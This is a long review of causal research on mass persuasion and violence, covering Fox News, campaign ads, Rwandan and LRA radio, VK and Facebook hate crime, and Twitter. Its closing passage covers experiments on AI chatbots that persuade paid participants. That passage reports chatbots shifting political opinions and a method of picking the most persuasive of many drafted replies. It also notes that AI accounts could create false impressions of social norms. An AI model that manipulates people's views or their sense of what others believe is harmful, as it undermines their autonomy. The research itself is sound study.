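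Martin and Yurukoglu also found that Fox News's total effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as its audience increased and its coverage became more conservative. DellaVigna and Kaplan report no decline by 2004. If viewers had been persuaded only because they did not yet know the channel's slant, the effect should have faded as they learned it.

Fox News also seems to have shifted people's general politics as well as their view of one candidate. Republicans running for the Senate gained 0.7 percentage points of the vote where the channel was available, though it barely mentioned most of them. The effect was no larger in New York, where Hillary Clinton's race got more attention on two leading Fox programmes than all the other Senate races combined. Some of the gain came from people who would not otherwise have voted, especially in Democratic districts, but the evidence on turnout is less consistent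 than that on vote shares.

### Campaigns that hardly move anyone

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits to voters' homes, with nine original ones. The new experiments increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero in both sets.

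Kalla and Broockman (2017) did find exceptions. Contact months before an election can change people's survey answers soon afterwards, but according to Mother Jones the change had worn off by Election Day. Campaigns can also do better by running early experiments to identify persuadable voters, as the canvassing group Working America did. Those voters remained persuadable until the election. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition.

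Campaign advertising has similarly small effects. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports a survey experiment repeated week after week during the 2016 presidential campaign. Its 59 experiments tested 49 real advertisements with 34,000 people, some of whom saw a placebo advertisement instead. Inattention cannot explain the results, because more than 90 percent of those shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one.

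*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives the corrected figures. The average advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by 0.056 points on the survey's scale, in the intended direction. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 2 points. Effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, between battleground and other states, or between attacks and positive messages.

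Results from actual voting are similar. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly chose which precincts received advertisements, and voters saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times in total. The effect on the Democratic vote share was small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

### How large is the gap?

The 0.7-point effect of an advertisement is similar in size to the effect of Fox News, but everybody in the treatment group saw the advertisement, while few additional people watched Fox News. If half the participants already supported the candidate the advertisement was meant to help, its persuasion rate is 0.7 divided by 0.5, or 1.4 percent, and about 4 percent at the upper limit of the estimate.

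| Message | Typical exposure | Effect on votes (points) | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coughlin, 1936 | Weekly talks, often for years | −2.4 for Roosevelt per standard deviation of signal | 28 |
| Fox News, 2000 | Up to four years of daily access | +0.4 to +0.7 for Republicans where available | 3 to 28 |
| One advertisement, 2016 | One viewing | +0.7, not significant | About 1.4, if half were open to persuasion |
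| Campaign contact, 49 experiments | Mostly brief | 0 on average | 0 on average |

Part of the gap may come from the methods, since only the campaign researchers assigned their messages at random. The campaign experiments also measure the effect of one more visit or advertisement in a race that already has many. As The New Republic points out, no candidate will stop advertising on television to provide a control group. The experiments could therefore find no effect from an additional advertisement even if the campaign as a whole has one.

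The broadcasts also lasted far longer, and repetition is the most obvious explanation for their larger effects. A regular viewer who watches 14 hours of Fox News a week sees the equivalent of 1,680 thirty-second advertisements. The effects of single messages fade quickly, so a channel that renews them every day could sustain them. Martin and Yurukoglu's finding that the effect grew with the audience fits this account, but none of these studies varied the months of exposure while keeping the message the same. Repetition remains a plausible conjecture, and it does not explain why Coughlin's effect persisted after he left the air, if it did.

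The idea that propaganda persuades through trust in a personality is also conjecture. Wang argues that people believed Coughlin partly because he was a priest, and the results for Catholic counties are consistent with this. But Catholics may have responded to his message for other reasons, and Fox News changed votes without depending on one man. Hitler's campaign visits did little in most elections, which is another reason not to credit charisma with too much.

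### What happens when partisans watch the other side

Competing information is the explanation with the best direct test. The effect of Fox News was 0.13 to 0.19 points smaller for every ten extra channels a town's cable system offered. Other news may have corrected what Fox viewers heard, or people with more sport and films to choose from may have watched less Fox News.

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested the role of information by changing what committed viewers watched. According to the Columbia Journalism Review (2022), they recruited about 800 regular Fox News viewers who seldom watched its more liberal rival, CNN. Ninety-two percent were Republicans. In September 2020 they paid more than 300 of the viewers, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them to make sure they did. The group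 averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month.

These viewers learned new information, and their political attitudes became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that the main mechanism they saw was "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports information that helps its side and omits information that hurts it. Even viewers who know the network is biased cannot easily correct for stories it didn't run.

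The experiment is strong evidence that one-sided news affects even firm partisans, and that its effects depend partly on what they don't hear elsewhere. It does not show how many votes would have changed. It also cannot separate the effect of new information from that of repetition, because the participants watched about 25 hours of CNN.

Researchers paid these viewers to watch CNN, and it still influenced them, so people need not seek out a source to be influenced by it. Willingness to watch matters more for who gets exposed. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have power partly because their viewers do not want to watch the alternatives. Even in a free media market, then, a channel can have something like a monopoly over its own audience while its rivals broadcast to everyone else.

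Studies of talk radio do not settle how much a right of reply would help. From 1949 until its repeal in 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to give time to opposing views. Pienkny found that counties more exposed to the growth of conservative talk radio after the repeal moved towards the Republicans. But research by Engist, Matzko and Merkus, described in ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024), found that conservative radio also changed votes in the 1950s and 1960s, while the rule was in force.

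### Party loyalty near an election

By the autumn of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and need little more than the party label on the ballot to choose a candidate. This could explain why early persuasion disappears by Election Day. The campaign experiments partly support this explanation, since their effects depended on timing. But the early experiments often measured opinions soon after contact, so forgetting could produce the same pattern.

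Coppock and colleagues' results give no further support to the idea that party labels make persuasion harder. If they did, advertisements should work better in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party. The estimated effect on ratings of candidates was instead smaller in primaries, though not significantly. Coughlin and Fox News also changed votes in general elections with party labels on every ballot, and Broockman and Kalla changed loyal Republicans' views within weeks of a general election. Party loyalty may be enough to prevent a leaflet or a phone call from persuading voters, but it did not prevent persuasion by a source they heard for months.

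## Radio used to reduce violence in Central Africa

Researchers have also studied radio broadcasts meant to reduce hostility, including two efforts in Rwanda after the genocide and one aimed at the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group from Uganda. The studies of RTLM and Nazi radio could not show whether listeners changed their opinions or only felt freer to act on them. The studies of post-genocide radio in Rwanda come closer to separating these explanations because they measured attitudes as well as behaviour.

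A broadcast can influence behaviour in at least three ways. It can change personal beliefs, such as whether marriage between ethnic groups helps keep the peace. It can change perceived norms, meaning what listeners think other people do or approve of. And it can give practical information about the consequences of acting, as RTLM did when it told killers they would go unpunished.

### A soap opera about two villages

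In 2004 LaBenevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, launched a Rwandan radio soap opera called *Musekeweya*, or *New Dawn*. In the story, land runs short, the government favours one of two neighbouring villages, and people from the other village attack it. The plot mirrors the history of Hutu and Tutsi but doesn't name either group, because the censors would not have allowed the names. A young couple, one from each village, defy their leaders and start a peace movement, while other characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

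*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) tested the programme in 12 communities, with 40 adults from each. Paluck matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about AIDS and reproductive health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group. The groups assigned the health soap opera agreed not to listen to *Musekeweya* on their own radios until the year was over.

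At the end, participants said how strongly they agreed with a series of statements:

| Statement (paraphrased) | Paluck's category | Agreement among *Musekeweya* listeners, compared with the health groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | No clear difference |
| Bystanders share responsibility for evil acts | Belief | No clear difference |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | No clear difference |
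| People can recover from trauma | Belief | Lower, contrary to the programme's message |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | No clear difference |
| People should speak up when they disagree | Norm | Higher |
| My children may marry outside our group | Norm | Higher |
| Trusting people is not naive | Norm | Higher |
| People should talk about painful experiences | Norm | Higher |

The effect on marriage advice was fairly large. A year of *Musekeweya* would have lowered someone's chance of telling their children to marry within the group from 50 percent to about 40 percent. Listeners also reported slightly more empathy for prisoners, survivors, poor people and political leaders.

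Some beliefs had little room to change, because both groups already rated the statements about small acts and about marriage about 3.6 out of 4 on average. Other messages contradicted what people remembered. The programme taught that mass violence does not come suddenly, but one participant said the genocide "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

Paluck concludes that the programme changed perceived norms and not personal beliefs. The questionnaire only partly supports this, because most of the norm statements were about what participants themselves thought people should do. Only the statement about mistrust was about what their community was like, and answers to it did not change. The group discussions are better evidence that listeners were thinking about other people's reactions. *Musekeweya* listeners said more often that a mixed marriage sets an example and changes attitudes in the family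 and community (27 percent of comments, compared with 5.7 percent).

### Speaking up in front of neighbours

*Musekeweya* also seems to have made people more willing to say uncomfortable things in public. In private interviews, people in both the health and *Musekeweya* groups said there was mistrust in their community. When they spoke in front of their neighbours, 39 percent of comments in the health groups denied it, compared with 7 percent in the *Musekeweya* groups.

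At a farewell party, Paluck's team gave each community a stereo and tapes of the series, and the participants had to decide how to share them. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed handing the stereo to the local authority and everyone else agreed. In the *Musekeweya* groups, somebody more often objected, for example by suggesting that the group elect one of its own members to look after it. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions in the six *Musekeweya* communities and one in the six health communities, and the same numbers of comments about the group's ability to cooperate. These numbers are tiny, but the *Musekeweya* community had the higher combined count in all six pairs. If the programme had no effect and there were no ties, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

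The survey results are less certain than a sample of 480 would normally make them, because Paluck randomised whole communities and the usual methods for estimating error tend to overstate precision when there are only 12 groups. Everyone also listened in a group, where they heard what the programme recommended and saw how their neighbours responded to it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether *Musekeweya* would have worked on people listening alone.

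*Mass Media, Behaviour Change & Peacebuilding*, a Behavioural Insights Team review by Silva, Bothen and colleagues, describes a similar result in Uganda. Videos about domestic violence made viewers more willing to report it, and women experienced less violence over the next six months. Viewers also became more likely to think that the community would step in after a report, and less likely to expect trouble for the person who made it, but their attitudes to violence against women did not measurably change. According to the review, many media campaigns have no effect and some make things worse.

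### One Rwandan identity

After the genocide, Rwanda's new Tutsi-led government under Paul Kagame ran a much larger campaign to replace ethnic identities with a national one. It removed ethnic terms from the census, rewrote schoolbooks and made people work together on community projects once a month. It also used Radio Rwanda, which it now controlled, to promote this national identity.

In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) used the reception design to study the station's effect on 438 farmers from 52 villages. About half of the farmers lived within reach of its signal. Blouin and Mukand controlled for distance to the nearest transmitters, old RTLM coverage and genocide prosecutions. The government does not normally let researchers ask people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi, so they asked whether participants qualified for a fund for genocide survivors, which is open only to Tutsi.

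One of their tests measured how much people sorted others by ethnicity, without mentioning ethnicity to them. An interviewer showed each participant photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, participants had to match the statements to the photographs, and they earned money for correct answers. A person who thinks in ethnic terms will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another. Random guessing would put about 42 percent of errors within the same ethnic group, but the actual average was 86 percent. Radio Rwanda's signal lowered this figure by 10 to 13 percentage points. This implies that people who could receive the station still made roughly 80 percent of their errors within the same group, so ethnicity remained important to them.

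Participants also chose five strangers they would like to work with. Those from villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other ethnic group. They reported more trust in the other group, but no more in their own. When offers were private, they also offered the other group 47 percent more in a trust game, in which one player hands money to another hoping to get more back.

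### Trust under surveillance

Critics of the Rwandan government argue that its citizens only pretend to be reconciled. Citizens have good reason to pretend, because the law against "genocide ideology" is vague enough to cover "stirring up ill feelings", and the ruling party has informants in the villages.

Blouin and Mukand addressed this by having some participants play the trust game in public. In villages without reception, public offers were over 25 percent higher than private ones, as one would expect if people were trying to appear more trusting than they were. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same. Private offers were also higher in villages with reception than in those without, which should not have happened if the radio had only taught people what to say in public.

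The comparison makes it less likely that participants were only pretending, but they may not have believed that the private game was private. The government had approved the study, and local political representatives had supplied the lists of possible participants. People who often heard the government's message may have been more careful in every setting. The photograph test is harder to fake, so it is the best evidence that the broadcasts changed how people saw one another.

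The same problem affects Paluck's study, but less severely. Participants might have endorsed tolerance to please the researchers or the authorities, but then they should have endorsed the programme's other messages too. People trying to seem obedient would also be unlikely to disagree with a plan to give the stereo to the local authority.

Neither study can show what the broadcasts would have done in a freer country. The law, the schoolbooks and the compulsory work applied to villages with and without reception, and Radio Rwanda had almost no competition in news. The studies measured attitudes and small acts of cooperation, so we don't know whether either broadcast prevented any violence.

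### Calling fighters home

Joseph Kony formed the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) in northern Uganda in 1988. It abducted children and forced them to fight, and its war caused an estimated 100,000 deaths. Fighters who tried to leave risked execution, and many feared going home, sometimes because the LRA had made them kill relatives or friends. In 2000 Uganda offered an amnesty, and two local radio stations began urging fighters to come back. After an offensive in 2008 scattered the LRA across the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and South Sudan, the United Nations and the American charity Invisible Children helped build or expand radio stations there.

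Some broadcasts explained the amnesty and told fighters where they could surrender safely. In others, parents promised forgiveness and former fighters described their new lives. *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) estimated how these messages affected the conflict.

Their 2018 draft, *The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2018), explains the method. They divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres wide and calculated how much messaging reached each square every year from 2008 to 2015:

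intensity = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …

Here c is the share of the square that a station covers, and h is the number of minutes per day it broadcasts these messages. If one station covers 40 percent of a square and broadcasts them for 60 minutes, while another covers 50 percent and broadcasts them for 30 minutes, the intensity is 24 plus 15, or 39 minutes. Because stations opened and improved their antennas at different times, the researchers could compare each square with itself over time. They also controlled for distance from the antennas and for trends in each part of the region. Other programmes on the same stations had no effect on the conflict, which suggests that the messages themselves mattered.

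According to AEA's *Rebel radio* (2020), the published study found that the broadcasts led to about 1,151 fewer deaths and accounted for 297 (about one in seven) of the 2,073 fighters and captives who returned. Both estimates were roughly twice as high in the 2018 draft, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The draft also reports that less than half an hour of messaging a day made little difference, while more than an hour reduced deaths by about 15 percent and increased returns by 6 percent. This fits the idea that repetition makes broadcasts more effective. The percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count so that they could take logarithms even for squares with no deaths.

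The messages also led the LRA to loot more, especially food, probably because its weakened units were struggling to survive. *The Reach of Radio* (2017), the first draft, also reported more abductions to replace the missing fighters, but the 2018 draft found no significant change. Rigterink and Schomerus, cited in the 2018 draft, found that the broadcasts made civilians in South Sudan more afraid of an LRA attack.

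### Why fighters believed the radio

Nobody could record who was listening in the bush, but in a survey of former fighters in Congo, about two thirds said they had heard the messages themselves and 94 percent said they had heard other members discussing them. Two thirds said the broadcasts had influenced their decision to return. These figures may exaggerate the effect on the whole group, because the survey could not include anyone who had stayed in it or died.

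Kony seems to have considered the broadcasts dangerous. The Independent reported that he banned all but his most senior commanders from listening. Kenneth Banya, his chief military adviser until the Ugandan army captured him, secretly passed the messages to younger fighters. He had heard former commanders say they had been welcomed home, and explained that "these men are not liars, so I trusted them". Researchers writing in Good Authority found that messages worked best when they targeted particular commanders, for example with recordings from relatives or recent defectors.

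Armand and colleagues could not separate the effect of practical instructions from that of emotional appeals, because stations that broadcast one usually broadcast the other. A single message can also combine the two. A mother who says on air that the village has forgiven her son tells him what his neighbours accept and what will happen to him if he returns. The Ugandan videos likewise changed what viewers thought others would do, along with how risky they thought it was to report violence.

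The increase in fighters leaving came mainly from people who left alone or in pairs. This fits a private calculation about safety better than a change in what whole units found acceptable, which should have led more fighters to leave together. But this evidence is weak, because a large group would also have found it harder to leave unnoticed.

Economic conditions may also have mattered. The messages worked better when cotton prices rose, perhaps because farming then paid more, but worse when groundnut oil prices rose. Armand and colleagues could not say exactly why the two crops had opposite effects.

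Fighters also had to believe that the armed forces would honour the offer. *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* (2016) describes how the radio campaign worked with military actors. Some escapees told Good Authority's researchers that they preferred to surrender to American troops because they feared the Ugandan authorities. By 2015 more than 27,000 former combatants had gone home under Uganda's amnesty, so the stations had real returnees to put on air. A false promise of safety would probably have stopped working once fighters heard what had happened to those who trusted it. A false impression of what other people accept, which many AI accounts might create, is harder for one person to check.

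## Social media and hate crime in Russia and Germany

Unlike a radio audience, which hears one sender, people on social media mostly hear from each other. A network can therefore spread hostile ideas and also bring together people who already hold them. To test whether this leads to violence, economists have compared social media use in different places with records of attacks on minorities. The evidence suggests that it can, mainly where hostility was already strong.

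### How a student forum became a natural experiment

VKontakte (VK) is Russia's equivalent of Facebook. In 2011 it had 55 million users in Russia, while Facebook had 6 million. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum he also ran. Most early users were his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives in their home cities. Because people join a network that their friends already use, cities with a few more early users continued to have more users for years.

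*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) uses this accident much as other studies use hills that block a radio signal. It looks at how many students each of 625 cities sent to the university in Durov's years, controlling for the numbers sent in the years just before and after. Only the number from Durov's years predicted VK use in 2011.

Bursztyn and colleagues took their data on violence from the SOVA Center, a Russian organisation that records murders, assaults and death threats motivated by hatred. It counted 933 such crimes in these cities between 2007 and 2015, or about 1.5 per city over the nine years. The researchers measured earlier nationalism by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party that won 9.2 percent nationally.

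### More attacks where nationalists were already strong

Bursztyn and colleagues found no consistent effect of VK on hate crime across all cities, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how well Rodina had done before VK existed:

| Effect of 10% more VK users on hate crimes (%, with 95% confidence interval) | City with the lowest Rodina vote | City with the highest Rodina vote |
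|---|---|---|
| All hate crimes | −4.3 (−11.6 to 0.6) | +21.7 (4.5 to 47.4) |
| Ethnic hate crimes by one person | +0.3 (−2.4 to 4.4) | +12.2 (0.3 to 35.8) |
| Ethnic hate crimes by several people | −5.4 (−11.9 to −1.0) | +15.5 (−0.9 to 40.2) |

The increase of 21.7 percent applies to an extreme case. The coefficients imply that Rodina's best result was about 21 points above its average, while its worst was only 5 points below. In a city 5 points above the average, 10 percent more users would have increased hate crimes by about 5.5 percent. As in the LRA study, the percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count.

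The significant decrease in group attacks in the least nationalist city resembles the apparent backlash against Nazi radio in towns without a medieval pogrom. But the model fits a straight line to how the effect changes with Rodina's vote share, so a steep increase in the effect among nationalist cities could by itself produce a negative estimate for the least nationalist one.

Student numbers also predicted VK use only weakly. The F-statistic, a standard measure of how strong such a link is, was 6.4, below economists' traditional minimum of 10. The confidence intervals in the table account for this weakness, which is one reason they are wide.

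A placebo test for 2004–2006 found no significant increase in hate crime in the cities where VK later spread fastest, even the most nationalist ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the records for those years are incomplete and include just 34 victims.

VK could also have made hate crimes more visible without making them more common, because SOVA was more likely to hear of attacks that people discussed online. This bias should have been worst in small cities with little local news, but when Bursztyn and colleagues excluded small cities, the estimates were larger, though no longer statistically significant. The effect also did not grow as VK grew. Better reporting could explain the main result only if VK had improved reporting mostly in nationalist cities.

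### Finding accomplices or changing minds

People who attack in a group have to find each other first, and a social network makes that easier. If VK only helped them do this, it should have increased group attacks but not attacks by individuals. That would be more like RTLM's apparent effect on militias, which extended to neighbouring villages, than like mass persuasion.

Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that VK affected hate crime through both coordination and persuasion, partly because its effect depended more strongly on earlier nationalism for attacks by groups than for attacks by individuals. The evidence for this difference is thin. In the most nationalist city, the estimated increases in the two kinds of ethnic attack were similar, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The increase in attacks by individuals is better evidence of persuasion, because finding accomplices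 cannot explain it, although a lone attacker could still have found practical information online.

The researchers looked for persuasion directly in a 2018 survey of 4,447 people in 124 cities. Half saw four statements unrelated to ethnicity, and the other half saw the same four plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." Participants reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit agreeing with the fifth. The difference between the two groups' average counts implies that 38 percent agreed with it. The researchers also asked the first group directly about the statement, and 33 percent agreed.

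A 10 percent increase in a city's VK users raised this hidden measure of hostility by about 9.5 percentage points. That estimate is too large to take literally, because at the same rate, doubling the number of users would raise the average from 38 percent to about 104 percent. Its 95 percent confidence interval also just includes zero. The survey is better evidence that VK increased hostility than of the size of the increase.

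The number of people who openly admitted such hostility did not rise with VK use. If the network had worked mainly by making xenophobia seem acceptable, more people should have admitted to it. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that VK pushed opinions towards both extremes, which gave xenophobes more reason to fear their neighbours' disapproval. Paluck drew the opposite conclusion about *Musekeweya*, which she thought had changed norms but not beliefs. But the Russian survey took place years after most of the recorded crimes, and it cannot show what attackers believed when they acted.

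### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees came to Germany in 2015 and 2016. In a draft of *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and February 2017, including 2,226 cases of property damage, 534 assaults and 225 arson attacks.

The researchers compared these incidents with activity on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party opposed to immigration. They measured online anger by the number of posts on the page each week that contained the German word for refugee, and each municipality's exposure by the share of its residents who were active on the page. They then tested whether attacks increased more in municipalities with greater exposure during weeks with more of these posts. This method controls for lasting differences between municipalities and for any change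 that affected the whole country equally.

To illustrate the size of the effect, they compared Bochum and Hannover, which differed by about 2.9 page users per 10,000 residents. A week of high anger had about 123 more posts than a quiet one. With the estimated coefficient, this gives:

0.369 × 2.86 × 122.8 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.013

Attacks therefore rose more between a quiet week and an angry one in the city with more page users. The difference was 0.013 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers, about 35 percent of the weekly average of 0.038.

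*Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (Marginal Revolution, 2018), a post on an economics blog, criticised an earlier version of the study, noting that posts and attacks both jumped after men harassed women in Cologne on New Year's Eve, so the news could have caused both. The study's method removes the nationwide effect of such news, but the news might still have angered people more in places with many AfD supporters, whether or not they used Facebook.

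Müller and Schwarz reply that the AfD's share of the vote did not predict where attacks increased once they accounted for users of its Facebook page. This only partly answers the objection, because people active on a party's page are probably more committed than the average voter. They got similar results when they measured Facebook use by activity on the German page for Nutella, a chocolate spread. According to Marginal Revolution, that page had only about 22,000 identifiable interactions in Germany, or five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that no local data on Facebook use existed and that the Nutella page was a valid substitute because its users had no link to far-right activity.

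The blog also objected to press reports that attacks increased by about 50 percent where Facebook use was well above average. That figure compares places with each other. Müller and Schwarz had told *The New York Times* that the effect accounted for about a tenth of all anti-refugee violence.

### When the connection fails

If Facebook contributes to attacks, there should be fewer of them when people cannot use it. Müller and Schwarz identified 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, and found about 70 percent fewer attacks in these cases. They also found about 40 percent fewer attacks in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages. During both kinds of outage, when anti-refugee posts increased, attacks no longer rose more in places where more people used the AfD page. This also makes it unlikely that attacks were simply causing the posts, because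 an outage would then have stopped the posts but not the attacks.

The result for internet outages depends on few events. The average municipality had about seven attacks per 1,000 weeks, so at that rate only about two attacks would have happened in the 313 cases without an outage. The 70 percent decrease may therefore mean only one or two fewer attacks. When Müller and Schwarz repeated their main test with 500 sets of randomly chosen fake outages, about 3 percent of the sets produced a result at least as strong.

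Germany had about 30 attacks in an average week, but only eight nationwide Facebook outages. The 40 percent decrease in attacks could partly reflect weeks that would have been calmer anyway. The comparison between municipalities avoids that problem, but about 5 percent of the fake sets of outages gave a result at least as strong.

An internet outage also interrupts work, news and private messages, so its effect may not come from the loss of Facebook. But Müller and Schwarz found that internet outages had no larger effect where people used the internet more in general, and the Facebook outages left the rest of the internet working. Neither fact rules out the possibility, raised on Marginal Revolution, that attackers used Facebook only to organise, as they might once have used the telephone.

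The types of attack do not settle this. Müller and Schwarz found significant effects on arson, assault and property damage but not on incidents at demonstrations, which seem to need the most organising. The estimate for demonstrations was too imprecise to be significant, but it was about as large as the estimate for property damage relative to how often each kind of incident happened.

Outages could also have delayed the reporting of crimes, but the results held for incidents recorded by official sources, which were more than half of the total. Bursztyn and colleagues also warn that online anger may shift attacks to particular days without increasing their number. For example, an attacker kept offline one week could strike the next. The VK study is less vulnerable to this problem because it counts crimes over nine years.

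The published version, *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), reaches the same conclusion about outages. It adds that right-wing posts were narrower in content and more loaded than news reports, which could help explain why they provoked people more.

Germany's NetzDG law, passed in June 2017, threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to delete obviously unlawful posts. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that the law reduced attacks on refugees in towns with more far-right Facebook users. People could still use Facebook to contact each other, so this is better evidence than the outages that the content of posts mattered. But deleting posts might also have disrupted groups that organised in public.

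### Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crime in the United States

Twitter gained many of its first users at the 2007 South by Southwest festival in Texas. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz used where these early users lived to estimate Twitter's effect in American counties. Counties with higher Twitter use had more anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the increase began only with Donald Trump's campaign and came from places that already had nationalist groups, so Twitter alone is unlikely to have caused it.

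Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes over the following days. They predicted more xenophobic tweets by his followers and more mentions of Muslims on cable news, so part of the effect may have come through television.

*A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original paper's calculations and confirmed its main results. A one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with 32 percent more hate crimes. The replication makes calculation errors unlikely, but it can't show that the counties with early Twitter users were otherwise comparable to the rest.

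### The weaker evidence from Myanmar

Deejay, Wells and colleagues note in *Bad adopters or bad proponents of technology?* that analysts disagree about how much Facebook contributed to the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. Facebook was a key place for hate speech against Muslims there, and people often cite the country as the clearest case of social media causing mass violence.

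People in Myanmar mainly use the internet through Facebook, so Tähtinen used mobile phone coverage to estimate who had access to Facebook as it became more widely available. In the first version of the study, *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2021), access reduced conflict on average but may have escalated it where ethnic tension was high. The 2024 version found no overall association between access and conflict. The exception was the region of the Rohingya crisis, where conflict was slightly more likely in areas with access, but Tähtinen calls that evidence only suggestive.

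The average result changed between versions, so it deserves little weight. The possible exception fits the pattern in Russia but is too uncertain to confirm that pattern. As with radio, a comparison between areas would miss any nationwide effect.

### Worse attitudes without more support for violence

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan et al., 2025) reviewed 55 studies published up to 2021. Exposure to hateful content worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations in experiments, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.82. Exposure did not increase support for political violence, and the review found no direct effect on hate crimes.

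These findings do not necessarily contradict the studies of Russia, Germany and the United States, because the two kinds of research measure different things. Most studies in the review recorded the answers of ordinary participants, and its largest experiment had 1,112 of them. Very few people commit hate crimes. The 625 Russian cities had at least 12.5 million residents in total and fewer than one recorded hate crime per 13,000 residents over nine years. A message could make a few people violent without measurably changing the average participant's support for violence.

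Participants may also hide such support, as many Russians hid their dislike of other ethnic groups. And a network that helps violent people find each other can increase attacks without making anyone more approving of violence.

The review's finding of no effect on hate crimes is weak evidence, because only six of the 55 studies analysed online posts or geographic areas instead of individuals. The review also found that people exposed to more hate were more often violent offline, by 0.47 standard deviations. That figure comes from only two correlational studies, and violent people may be more likely to seek out hateful content.

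## AI chatbots in paid persuasion experiments

In chatbot experiments, researchers randomly assign people to have a persuasive conversation and record every word, whereas researchers studying radio and social media seldom know what a particular person heard or read. These conversations change opinions more than most campaign messages do. But the researchers pay people to take part, and usually measure their opinions immediately after the conversation.

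### How a trial works

Most of these studies are survey experiments with a similar design. The researchers recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. The British studies paid about £12 an hour. Participants rate how far they agree with a policy, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for the policy. The rest are a control group who have no persuasive conversation and often chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again.

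The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the chatbot moved opinion by 8 points. Everyone in the first group received the message, so the estimate needs no adjustment for exposure.

The earliest experiments tested short texts rather than conversations. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) used propaganda written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined that study with six others that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, although results varied widely between studies. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues,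 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Later, much larger experiments found that conversation does make AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared talking with a model to reading a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive with one model and 52 percent more with another.

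### Which features of a model matter

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from British adults in three experiments, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated how much various changes to the chatbot added:

| Change to the chatbot | Additional effect (points) |
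|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open-source models | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, differed in their post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from its initial mass of text. This difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would be expected to.

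The researchers trained a separate model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and the safeguards of the large AI companies would not stop it.

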